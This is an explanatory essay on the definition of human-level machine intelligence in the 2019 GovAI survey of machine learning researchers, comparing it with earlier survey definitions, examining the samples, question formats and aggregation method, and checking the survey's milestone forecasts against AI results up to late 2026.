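# The definition of human-level machine intelligence in the 2019 GovAI survey of machine learning researchers

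## The 2019 survey and the question it asked

In a late 2019 survey, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based in Oxford, and its partners asked machine learning researchers when they expected human-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as the point when machines, taken together, do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) combined the researchers' answers into one forecast, with an even chance of reaching that point by 2060.

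How informative that year is depends on the survey's definition of human-level machine intelligence. A 2016 survey of the same research community used a much more demanding definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, yet the two surveys produced nearly the same date. Researchers may have paid little attention to the wording, or a change in their expectations between 2016 and 2019 may have hidden its effect. How well we can distinguish these explanations depends on which researchers saw which question.

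### Why surveys need a definition

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years remained until "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". His brief published account doesn't define that level. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe that poll and a 2009 one that shows how much the choice of target can affect the answers. In the 2009 poll, 21 attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence gave dates for three targets. They thought there was a 50% chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a human in conversation, by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

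When Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, they avoided the term "human-level intelligence" because they thought it was elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They also avoided existing terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. They used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", and defined it by behavior. A system qualifies if it can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later regretted the word "most", because they had not said whether they meant most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. The two readings could differ widely, since a few occupations employ a great many people.

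Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reused this definition with a larger group of specialists. The median AI expert gave 2061 as the 50% date and the median robotics expert gave 2065, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. The wording had hardly changed, so most of the gap must have another cause. The likely cause is the choice of respondents, since 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose attendees tend to expect it sooner. Those attendees don't explain the whole gap, though, because the highly cited AI researchers in the same sample gave 2050, which is also earlier than the dates from Walsh's experts.

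For the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) kept the label "high-level machine intelligence" but deliberately made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey was the first in a series run by AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of advanced AI. Grace and colleagues noted that surveys with easier definitions should, other things being equal, give earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's results fit that expectation, but Walsh's experts had the easier definition and gave slightly later dates than the 2057 median in the 2016 survey.

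Comparisons within a single survey are cleaner, and in the one by Grace and colleagues the wording made a large difference. They asked a subset of their respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and after 122 years for full automation of labor. The two forecasts should roughly agree, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

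Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used percentages instead of the vague word "most". In the summer of 2018 they surveyed attendees of three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They asked about shares of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay, and avoided the usual names for advanced AI. An AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer, so a share of tasks is not the same as a share of jobs. The median respondent gave an even chance of AI systems collectively matching a typical human on 50% of tasks within 10 years, on 90% within 25 years and on 99% within 50. The questionnaire presented the shares in ascending order, which may have encouraged people to space out their answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain the 25-year gap between 90% and 99%.

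So the choice of definition or respondents can move a date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that differences in definition explain some of the wider field's disagreement over dates, but that much of it remains among people who share a definition and the same information.

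### Where "economically relevant" came from

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe co-authored the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Between the two, they surveyed 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their January 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, gives the definition they used in the American survey: machines can perform "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today", and perform each better than "the median human (today)".

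The 2019 survey of researchers repeats the core of this sentence nearly word for word. It also repeats the instruction to "ignore tasks that are legally or culturally restricted to humans", with the same example of jury service. The public questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B* used the same horizons for its probabilities as the later researchers' version: 10, 20 and 50 years. Zhang and colleagues name the surveys by Müller and Bostrom, by Grace, and by Gruetzemacher as forerunners of their question and don't mention the report on public attitudes. The phrase still almost certainly comes from that report, because the two surveys share so much text and two authors.

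The team revised the definition in three ways. They defined "almost all" as more than 90%, compared machines with the median person paid to do a task instead of the median human, and tied the list of tasks to O*NET, a US dataset of the tasks that make up current occupations. The 90% threshold and the word "collectively" may come from the questionnaire by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which uses both.

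They also changed the label. By 2019 three different definitions shared the name "high-level machine intelligence": Müller and Bostrom's, the stricter one from 2016, and Zhang and Dafoe's. Zhang and Dafoe had already conceded, in a note in their report on public attitudes, that many people would call their version human-level. The 2022 paper uses "human-level machine intelligence" for the new wording and "high-level machine intelligence" for the 2016 wording. It abbreviates both as HLMI, which makes the paper easy to misread.

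The American survey also offers evidence on how much the wording matters. Its respondents put the 50% date at 2026, some 35 years earlier than the researchers in the 2016 survey did. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the different definitions could explain such a large gap. As evidence, they also cited a 2017 pilot in which, they wrote, Americans gave similar answers under the 2016 definition. But the pilot text they print describes systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", a far lower standard than beating human workers at every task, so the pilot is weak evidence about the strict wording. The 2019 survey supports their doubt better, because researchers who read a definition close to the one the public saw still put the date at 2060.

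### Two groups of respondents, two definitions

GovAI and its partners contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The team wanted to match the population of the 2016 survey, which had drawn on the 2015 meetings of the same conferences. The team collected responses from 16 September to 13 October 2019. Because of a technical error, some questionnaires were missing questions, so the team collected responses to a corrected version from 10 to 14 March 2020.

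The survey received 524 responses, a rate of 20%. (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper on other parts of the questionnaire, counts 3,030 people contacted and reports a rate of 17%.) The forecasts come from far fewer people. The team dropped 214 who had skipped the forecasting questions, 12 whose answers did not rise in order, as cumulative probabilities must, and 2 who had typed unintelligible text instead of a number. That left 296 people with usable forecasts of some kind. The new sample is the 289 of them who gave a forecast for human-level machine intelligence, about 11% of the authors contacted.

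The team also wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. 84 replied (24%), and the team could match 49 of them, the recontacted group, individually to their earlier answers. The team knew of no one who had gone back to the same people for an AI forecast before.

The new sample saw the new, human-level definition. The recontacted group saw the old, high-level definition, so that their answers would be comparable with the ones they had given in 2016. That was a sensible choice for tracking changes of mind, but it means that no respondent forecast under both definitions and that the team did not assign the definitions at random. Three comparisons are possible:

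| Comparison | Definition | People | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2016 respondents and the new sample | different | different | different |
| The recontacted group in 2016 and in 2019 | same | same | different |
| The new sample and the recontacted group, both in 2019 | different | different | same |

Only the comparison between the recontacted group's two sets of answers isolates a single factor, the passage of time. Comparing the two groups' 2019 answers comes closest to testing the effect of the wording, but any difference could also reflect who was in each group.

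### Who answered

Respondents were somewhat more junior and more likely to work in academia than a random sample of 446 authors who had not responded. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, against 68% of non-respondents, and a third were doctoral students, against a fifth. Their mean h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work, was 14.4, against 19.7. The proportion of men was similar, at 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they "did not see evidence of concerning levels of response bias".

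That seems about right for forecast dates, because in the 2016 survey neither seniority nor citation count predicted when people expected high-level machine intelligence. The region where respondents took their first degree did predict it, with people educated in Asia expecting it much sooner than people educated in North America, but the new respondents and non-respondents were fairly similar by region. However, the comparison covers all 524 respondents, including the 214 who skipped the forecasting questions, so it can't show whether those who did forecast were typical.

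The recontacted group is less balanced. Only 14% of the 2016 respondents who answered again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not, though the difference was no longer significant once the authors controlled for other characteristics. Given the regional pattern in 2016, this imbalance probably makes the group's forecasts later. That would bias comparisons with the new sample, but not comparisons of the same people's answers from the two years.

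The choice of conferences also limits both groups. The companion paper notes that ICML and NeurIPS authors lean towards machine learning over other approaches to AI and towards theory over applications, and that industry researchers who work on products may be underrepresented.

### Two ways of asking for a date

Each respondent answered in one of two formats. Those given the fixed-years question estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in a given number of years, such as 10. Those given the fixed-probabilities question estimated the number of years until HLMI would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Both formats gave three points per respondent, and the analysts fitted a curve of probability rising over time through them.

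The formats are logically equivalent, so someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked for the 50% point. But Grace and colleagues found that answers differed between the formats in every prediction question they asked, and in both surveys the fixed-probabilities question drew earlier dates for HLMI. They found no clear guidance in earlier forecasting research on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two. The 2019 forecast of 2060 also combines both.

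Besides the definition, the two groups also differed slightly in the horizons used in the fixed-years question. The new sample gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The recontacted group gave them for 10, 20 and 40, which Zhang and colleagues say were the horizons used in 2016, though the 2017 paper lists 10, 25 and 50 in its general description of the format. Of the 49 people in the recontacted group, 22 received the fixed-years question and 27 the fixed-probabilities question.

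## What the 2019 definition says, clause by clause

The definition shown to the new sample has two sentences and a footnote, and appears in full only in the paper's supplement. Machines must be "collectively able to perform" more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, each "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". Tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, such as jury service, don't count. The footnote defines economically relevant tasks as all those in O*NET.

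In the main text, Zhang and colleagues give a shorter version without the year, the reference to O*NET or the exclusion. Their abstract gives a single definition for both kinds of HLMI, the point when machines can do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". This matches neither questionnaire, because it drops the comparison with paid workers and includes many things humans can do that aren't work. One sentence in the results also describes the 2060 forecast as being about "high-level machine intelligence", although the new sample had read the human-level wording. The introduction and conclusion use the right term, so this is surely a slip, but anyone who quotes the sentence will present a forecast about 90% of tasks as one about all tasks.

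### The two wordings compared

The recontacted group read the wording that Grace and colleagues used in 2016. Most of the differences between the two definitions make the 2019 one easier to meet.

| | Human-level wording (2019) | High-level wording (2016) | Effect of the 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Machines "collectively" | "Unaided machines" | Unclear, perhaps slightly easier |
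| How many tasks | More than 90% | "Every task" | Easier |
| Which tasks | Those in O*NET | No list | Easier |
| How well | Better than the median person paid for the task | Better than "human workers" | Probably easier |
| Workers of which year | 2019 | No year | Probably easier |
| Cost | No condition | More cheaply than human workers | Easier |
| What to leave out | Whole tasks that law or culture restricts to humans | Aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage | Unclear |
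| Use in practice | "Able to perform" | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | Unclear, probably none |
| Course of science | No assumption | No "major negative disruption" | Same bar, but later dates |

"Unaided" rules out human help, and the 2019 wording has no equivalent. A machine that writes a good report only after a person has split the job into steps might count under a generous reading of "collectively". But most readers would probably assume that the machines do the whole task themselves, and then the two wordings differ little on this point.

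Specifying 2019 fixes the level of human performance that machines have to beat. Under the 2016 wording, that level could rise as the technology improves. For example, machines might have to outdo an accountant who works with AI tools in 2035, who may be far better than one who worked without them in 2019.

The 2019 exclusion can set a higher or lower bar for machines than the 2016 one. For example, a hospice nurse's patients may want a person at the bedside. Under the 2016 wording, respondents ignore that preference and ask whether a machine could do the rest of the nursing. Under the 2019 wording, the task probably still counts, preference included, because neither law nor culture quite forbids a robot nurse. The machine may then do worse than a human. Where the law does reserve a task for humans, the 2019 wording is more lenient because it excludes the whole task. It is unclear how many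 tasks this removes. The only example given is jury service, which isn't an occupation and so wouldn't be in O*NET anyway.

The assumption about science changes the forecast but not what machines have to do. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that machines will meet the definition by some year if research continues normally, and a 10% chance of a war or a ban that would prevent it. The researcher should answer 60% under the 2016 wording, which includes the assumption, and 54% without it.

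Machines that met the definition of high-level machine intelligence would almost always meet the definition of human-level machine intelligence too. Someone who read both carefully should therefore rarely predict a later date for human-level machine intelligence, and then only because of concerns about disruption or the value people place on human company.

### Hard cases

The 2019 definition doesn't require any single machine to be general. It could be met by a collection of systems in which one reads X-rays, another drafts leases and several thousand more each handle a task or two, even if none of them can learn anything outside its specialty. Grace and colleagues wanted their version to capture what people mean by "general AI", as opposed to narrow AI, but the same collection would arguably satisfy it, since it also refers to "machines" in the plural. So neither forecast is directly about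 when one system will be able to take up any job.

Price is irrelevant to the 2019 definition. A machine that prepares tax returns slightly better than the median preparer, at a million dollars per return, counts towards human-level machine intelligence but fails the test for high-level machine intelligence because of its price. Nobody would use such a machine, so machines could reach the human level some time before they had much effect on employment.

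"Better" has no definition either. The questionnaire had more precise criteria for its shorter-range milestones. A laundry-folding robot had to work "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and better driving meant driving "more safely and efficiently". For human-level machine intelligence, respondents had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a robot that cooks excellent food very slowly is a better cook than a person.

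The definition includes physical work, since O*NET covers roofers, dental hygienists and cooks as well as accountants. If, for example, 30% of its tasks required physical work, software that did everything else perfectly would cover only 70% of tasks, short of the 90% threshold. The real share depends on how one sorts tasks that mix thinking and physical work, but it must be well above 10%, so machines can't meet the definition without capable robots. People who read the 2060 date as a forecast about office work, or about AI systems that run only on computers, misread it.

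Tasks that people invent after 2019 don't count, because nobody was paid to do them in 2019, which leaves no median worker to compare the machine with. One could still argue that new tasks join the list as they appear, since the footnote mentions "current occupations" without naming a version of O*NET, which the US Department of Labor keeps updating. If new tasks are excluded and automation creates a great deal of new work for people, machines could meet the 2019 definition while most people still have jobs. Under the 2016 wording, machines would have to be able to do the new work too.

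To meet the 2019 definition, a system must do better than the median worker, whereas a tie was enough under Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well as". The 2019 standard is still modest, because a machine can meet it while doing worse than nearly half the people in the occupation. The definition also doesn't specify where those people live. O*NET describes American jobs, but "the median human paid" to teach or to keep accounts could be the median in the United States or in the world, and the two may differ a good deal.

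### Counting tasks

O*NET lists roughly 19,000 tasks across about 1,000 occupations. The definition doesn't weight these tasks, so the natural reading is that each task counts once, whether it takes most of a working week or ten minutes.

Because the definition counts tasks, a date for human-level machine intelligence can't stand in for a date for the full automation of labor. An invented economy with 1,000 occupations of 20 tasks each has 20,000 tasks. If machines outperform the median worker at 19 of the 20 tasks in every occupation, they do 19,000 tasks, or 95%, and meet the definition. Yet every occupation still has one task that needs a person, so machines can't take over any occupation completely. If machines instead do every task in 900 occupations and none in the other 100, they do 18,000 tasks, or exactly 90%. Those 900 occupations could run without people, but the machines wouldn't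 meet the definition, which requires more than 90%.

Weighting tasks by working time can change whether machines meet the definition. In the economy where machines do 19 out of 20 tasks, suppose the remaining task takes up 30% of the hours in each occupation, as talking to patients might for a doctor. Machines then do 95% of the tasks but only 70% of the work by time, so they fall short. They would fall short even if the remaining task took up only 10% of the hours.

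Weighting the tasks can also raise the machines' score. Suppose machines can do every task in 850 occupations that account for 95% of all hours worked, and none in the other 150, where an hour's work pays three times as much. They reach 85% and fail if every task counts equally, 95% and pass if tasks are weighted by hours, and 86% and fail if tasks are weighted by wages. The definition names O*NET as the list to use, which Müller and Bostrom had left open, but it doesn't specify how much each item on the list should count.

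Respondents almost certainly didn't do calculations like these. The questionnaire described O*NET in one sentence, and presumably few of them looked through its 19,000 tasks. The clause is still useful because it gives later readers something to check the forecasts against.

Most respondents probably pictured something looser, such as machines doing nearly all jobs. If so, the exact threshold and the choice of list had little influence on the dates they gave.

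### Whether machines meet the bar today

A direct test would be laborious but possible. Testing machines on a random sample of 400 of the 19,000 tasks would give the share they do better than the median paid worker to within about three percentage points. Measuring the human side is harder, because for most tasks there is no record of how well that worker did them in 2019. Researchers would have to hire ordinary workers now, keep them away from AI tools and assume that workers' skills had stayed much the same since 2019.

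GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, is the existing test most closely linked to O*NET. It covers most of the O*NET "Work Activities", which are broader categories than O*NET's tasks, for 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026, *GDPval*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, describes these occupations as high-earning and predominantly digital. Each of GDPval's 1,320 tasks requires a piece of work such as a document, spreadsheet or presentation. A specialist in the field compares the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and can call a tie. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 had won or tied 84.9% of the comparisons.

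GDPval's figure and the 2019 definition's 90% measure different things, though they look close. GDPval's figure includes ties, while the definition requires machines to do better than the median worker. However, the professionals whose work the tasks represent had 14 years of experience on average, so a tie with one of them may well mean beating the median worker. GDPval's figure is also a share of comparisons, while the definition's 90% is a share of tasks. A model could score 85% by beating the expert 85% of the time at every task, which would make it the better worker at all of them, or by always winning at some tasks and always losing at the rest.

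The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses work that people were paid for and has no link to O*NET. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans and animated videos, which took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. A project counts as automated if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) reported that the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

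GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals in 85% of the comparisons on GDPval but only 6% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, which compares earlier results from the two benchmarks, points to the instructions as an explanation for the gap. GDPval's are detailed, while the Remote Labor Index uses the underspecified briefs that freelancers receive. The kind of work must matter too. On one architectural project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

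Whole projects are also harder to complete than single tasks. If a project had 20 independent steps and a machine got each one right 91% of the time, it would complete only about 15% of projects without an error. Real steps aren't independent, and getting a step right isn't the same as beating the median worker at it. Still, a score like Fable 5's doesn't show that machines are far below 90% of tasks. The index also limits spending to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. A machine that could finish the job only by spending more would fail on the index but count under the 2019 definition.

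Newer results don't fill the gap. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, have no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first, but it rates models relative to another model, so it can't show how they compare with a human worker. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best pass rate, 45.9%, on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional workflows, but that score measures success on set outcomes and doesn't compare the model with the median worker.

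Automated grading won't make a full test cheap yet either. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out most of what O*NET covers. Neither tests physical work or compares machines with the median worker of 2019. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring and customer service. Machines probably don't meet the definition yet, mainly because of the physical tasks.

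## The forecasts the definition produced

The 289 researchers in the new sample, who read the human-level wording, gave machines a 10% chance of meeting the definition by 2034, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2107. Zhang and colleagues also list the sample's combined forecast as 5% by 2030, 18% by 2040, 34% by 2050 and 73% by 2080.

People usually quote only the median date, which leaves out how unsure the researchers were. Their forecast gives a 20% chance that human-level machine intelligence arrives by 2041 and the same chance that it arrives after 2088.

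Events have hardly tested this forecast so far. The forecast chance of human-level machine intelligence was about 1% by 2025 and 5% by 2030, so the group expected machines to still fall short in 2026. For now, better evidence of the forecast's reliability comes from how the analysts produced the date, what changed it, and how accurate the same researchers were on questions that have since been settled.

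### From three answers to a curve

The analysts turned each person's three answers into a full forecast by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. Each curve is determined by its scale and its shape. Doubling the scale doubles every waiting time. The shape controls how the chances change over time. With a shape of 1, an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely in every coming year, while with a higher shape it is unlikely at first and becomes more likely later.

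If someone answers that the probability will reach 10% in 13 years, 50% in 40 years and 90% in 93 years, a gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 24 years fits almost perfectly. Its probability after t years is 1 − (1 + t/24) × e^(−t/24), which matches all three answers to the nearest percentage point. The group's own forecast is similar but slightly narrower. Most people's answers don't fit so neatly, because a curve with two parameters can't match every set of three points exactly, so the analysts chose the curve with the smallest squared errors.

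They then took the median of the respondents' shapes and, separately, the median of their scales. The resulting curve may not match anyone's forecast. For example, three invented respondents might have shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 30, 50 and 10 years, respectively. Their curves reach 50% after about 21, 84 and 37 years, so the middle respondent's curve takes 37 years. A curve with the median shape of 2 and the median scale of 30 years takes about 50. So it is not quite right to call 2060 the median researcher's date.

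In their pre-analysis plan, the team had intended to average everyone's probabilities year by year, as Grace and colleagues had done in 2016. They switched to the median method because research on combining forecasts suggests that it is more accurate, and because it is simpler to compute and less sensitive to outliers. Averaging also pulls the combined probabilities towards the middle. If one person gives 2050 a 95% chance and another gives it 15%, the average is 55%, which reflects neither view.

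The team changed its method after seeing the data, but it also ran the planned method and got almost the same 50% date. There is therefore little reason to worry that it chose the new method to get a result it liked. The main difference is that the new method gives a steeper curve, and so a narrower range of dates.

Part of that steepness probably comes from the gamma curve, which always climbs to 100% eventually. No gamma curve can represent the view that there is a 20% chance machines will never meet the definition. Some respondents may well have held such views. One of them, asked about a different milestone, proving publishable theorems, put the 90% point 60,000 years away. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the curve and advise caution about the far end of the forecast, which makes 2107 the least reliable of the three headline dates.

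### What moved the date

The format of the question had a large effect. The paper reports that timelines were 57% shorter among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities question than among those who got the fixed-years question, but its regression implies that they were about 43% shorter. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years until a respondent's 50% date, and the coefficient for the format is −0.570. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio between years, so the timelines were e^(−0.570), or about 57%, as long. If the fixed-years question drew an answer of 60 years, the fixed-probabilities question would draw about 34, not the 26 that a 57% reduction would give.

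If the combined date of 2060 is roughly midway between the two formats in proportional terms, the fixed-probabilities question alone would have given a date around 2050, and the fixed-years question a date around 2073. The two dates would be more than 20 years apart, even though both groups read the same definition.

Zhang and colleagues don't know why the format matters so much and call for research on it. It may matter partly because many people who get the fixed-years question never name a 50% date. If someone gives probabilities of 2%, 10% and 30% for 10, 20 and 50 years, the 50% date comes from a curve fitted to those answers, and it can be very late.

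Respondents who took their first degree in Asia also seemed to give shorter timelines than those who took it in North America. The coefficient is −0.472, which means their timelines were about 38% shorter. The paper reports 49%, which doesn't match this coefficient even on the mistaken reading. Both estimates are imprecise. Based on the standard errors, the format could plausibly have shortened timelines by anywhere from 17% to 61%, and the regional difference could be anywhere from 2% to 60%.

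The authors ask anyone who cites these results to mention that none of them would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. A model with many predictors will often have a few that look significant by chance, so the correction sets a stricter threshold. With the 16 predictors in the full model, the strongest result would need a p-value below about 0.003. The p-value for the effect of the format is about 0.004, narrowly above that threshold, and the one for the regional gap is well above it.

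Even so, the format effect is very likely real, because Grace and colleagues found it in every prediction question they asked in 2016. They also found the regional gap, which makes it more credible too, though its size is very uncertain. None of the other respondent characteristics the 2019 survey measured clearly predicted their dates, including citations, years since their first degree, working in academia, and familiarity with AI safety.

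### How the milestone forecasts have turned out

Each respondent also forecast three nearer milestones from a list of more than 20, so about 36 people answered for each milestone. They estimated when it would be "achieved and made public", wording meant to make the forecasts easier to check. The table gives the combined forecasts for six of the milestones. Dates are in decimals, so 2030.6 means the summer of 2030.

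| Milestone | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2022.7 | 2024.3 | 2026.4 | Met in 2020 |
| Find a serious software vulnerability | 2022.6 | 2024.8 | 2028.1 | Met by 2025 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | 2028.7 | Probably not met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2026.5 | 2030.6 | 2036.1 | Met by January 2026 |
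| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2028.6 | 2034.1 | 2041.6 | Unclear |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2033.5 | 2044.1 | 2059.2 | Met except for one clause |

The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and the milestone requires a machine to do "as well as the best human entrants". The top human score in the December 2025 contest was 110 out of 120, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The company Axiom received the problems as the contest began, and its system AxiomProver solved all 12, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they should earn full marks.

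AxiomProver solved only eight of the problems within the time limit, which would have earned it at most 80 points under exam conditions. But the milestone doesn't mention time, and later systems are faster. *LEAP* (2026) reports that the LEAP system also solved all 12, in a total of 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver. As the survey worded it, machines met this milestone more than four years before the 50% date.

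The theorem milestone is much more demanding. Machines have to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish today, "including generating the theorems to prove". Progress towards it has been very fast. In January 2026, AI systems were proving some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these as low-hanging fruit. One of them had appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

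By June, AI systems were solving problems from working mathematicians' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four systems on ten such problems, under conditions that made human help very unlikely. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of them, and referees considered some of the solutions essentially publishable.

Then in October OpenAI released hundreds of papers in which a single model solved or made progress on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it was given. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and that at least three of the results are of the highest theoretical interest. A 9% success rate can still count as routine here, because these were major open problems and no human mathematician solves hundreds of those.

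The remaining clause is about generating the theorems, and in both cases people chose the problems. In about a quarter of OpenAI's 372 cases, the model proved only special cases, which it presumably picked itself. That is a small step towards posing its own questions, but it's a stretch to say that it satisfies the clause. Still, machines have done nearly everything else in the milestone about 17 years before the 50% date, and the forecast probability of reaching the whole milestone by 2033 was below 25%.

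The forecast for software vulnerabilities was much closer. The milestone requires a machine learning system to find a serious flaw in widely used software, mainly by reading the code. In the autumn of 2024, almost exactly on the forecast's 50% date, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory bug in the database engine SQLite. Whether this meets the milestone is debatable, because the developers fixed the bug before it reached an official release. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a flaw in the Linux kernel that attackers could reach over a network. This find seems to meet every requirement.

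Machines reached the Atari milestone first. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020, five or six months after most respondents had answered the survey and four years before the date by which they gave the milestone a 50% chance. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as met, although the benchmark has 57 games and the milestone refers to "all Atari games".

Laundry is the only one of the six milestones whose forecast now looks too early. A robot has to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median shop employee. Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, reports that a robot from the French company Gobano folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help, and that the company gives its success rate as 99.5%. But shop employees fold shirts, jumpers and trousers, which are harder to fold than flat, rectangular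 towels, and a success rate doesn't measure speed.

The evidence is weaker for clothes. 凤凰网's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), an August report from a Chinese news site, says that some new household robots still need several minutes per garment and may fail on unfamiliar types. A shop employee folds a shirt in well under a minute. The 50% date passed in early 2026, so the miss is small so far, and the forecast gave a 25% chance that robots would take until late 2028 or longer.

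The bestseller forecast is harder to judge, because the survey counts only public achievements and a publisher has little reason to reveal that a machine wrote a successful novel. Reaching the list also depends on marketing and readers' attitudes to AI, not just the quality of the book. The forecast gave only a 25% chance of this happening by the middle of 2028, so even if we knew that no machine had written a bestseller yet, we would learn little about the forecast's accuracy.

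The researchers were far too cautious about mathematics and, if anything, slightly too optimistic about laundry, so it is hard to use their record to correct the 2060 date. If progress on all other tasks outpaced the forecasts as it did in mathematics, human-level machine intelligence would come well before 2060. But the definition covers more than 90% of all tasks, including physical ones, so the slowest tasks to automate largely determine when machines meet it. The six milestones are also a small, hand-picked sample. When Zhang and colleagues checked the full list at the start of 2022, machines had reached one milestone, compared with the roughly 1.7 implied by the forecasts.

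### Whether near-term forecasts say anything about 2060

In the new sample, people who expected early milestones did not also tend to expect human-level machine intelligence early, which makes it harder to use the milestones to find out whose long-range dates to trust. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of date across 782 forecasts from 266 respondents and found no significant relationship with either of two statistical models (p = 0.695 and p = 0.785). In the first model, someone who expected to wait twice as long for human-level machine intelligence expected to wait only about 5% longer for a milestone. The estimate is rough, and the true figure could be as high as 30%, but even that would be a weak relationship.

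The changes since 2016 are consistent with this. For 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, the new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents had, by 29 years for the Putnam and 25 for the bestseller. The dates were earlier even though the 2019 question was harder, asking when a milestone would be publicly achieved and not just feasible. One statistical test found a significant overall shift, but another didn't. Still, it's odd that the dates for such impressive feats moved by decades while the date for machine intelligence barely changed, even though its 2019 definition was easier to meet.

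Perhaps researchers saw little connection between the milestones and doing nearly all human work. Or they may have thought carefully about the milestones but simply given a round number of decades for human-level machine intelligence. The survey results can't distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, the 2060 date carries little information about the definition.

A later survey tests more directly whether people who give early dates are better forecasters. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the year's developments and to say when they expected high-level machine intelligence, under the stricter wording. Epoch AI analyzed the results. The median forecasts for five AI benchmarks were fairly good. For example, the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%,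 and the actual top score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

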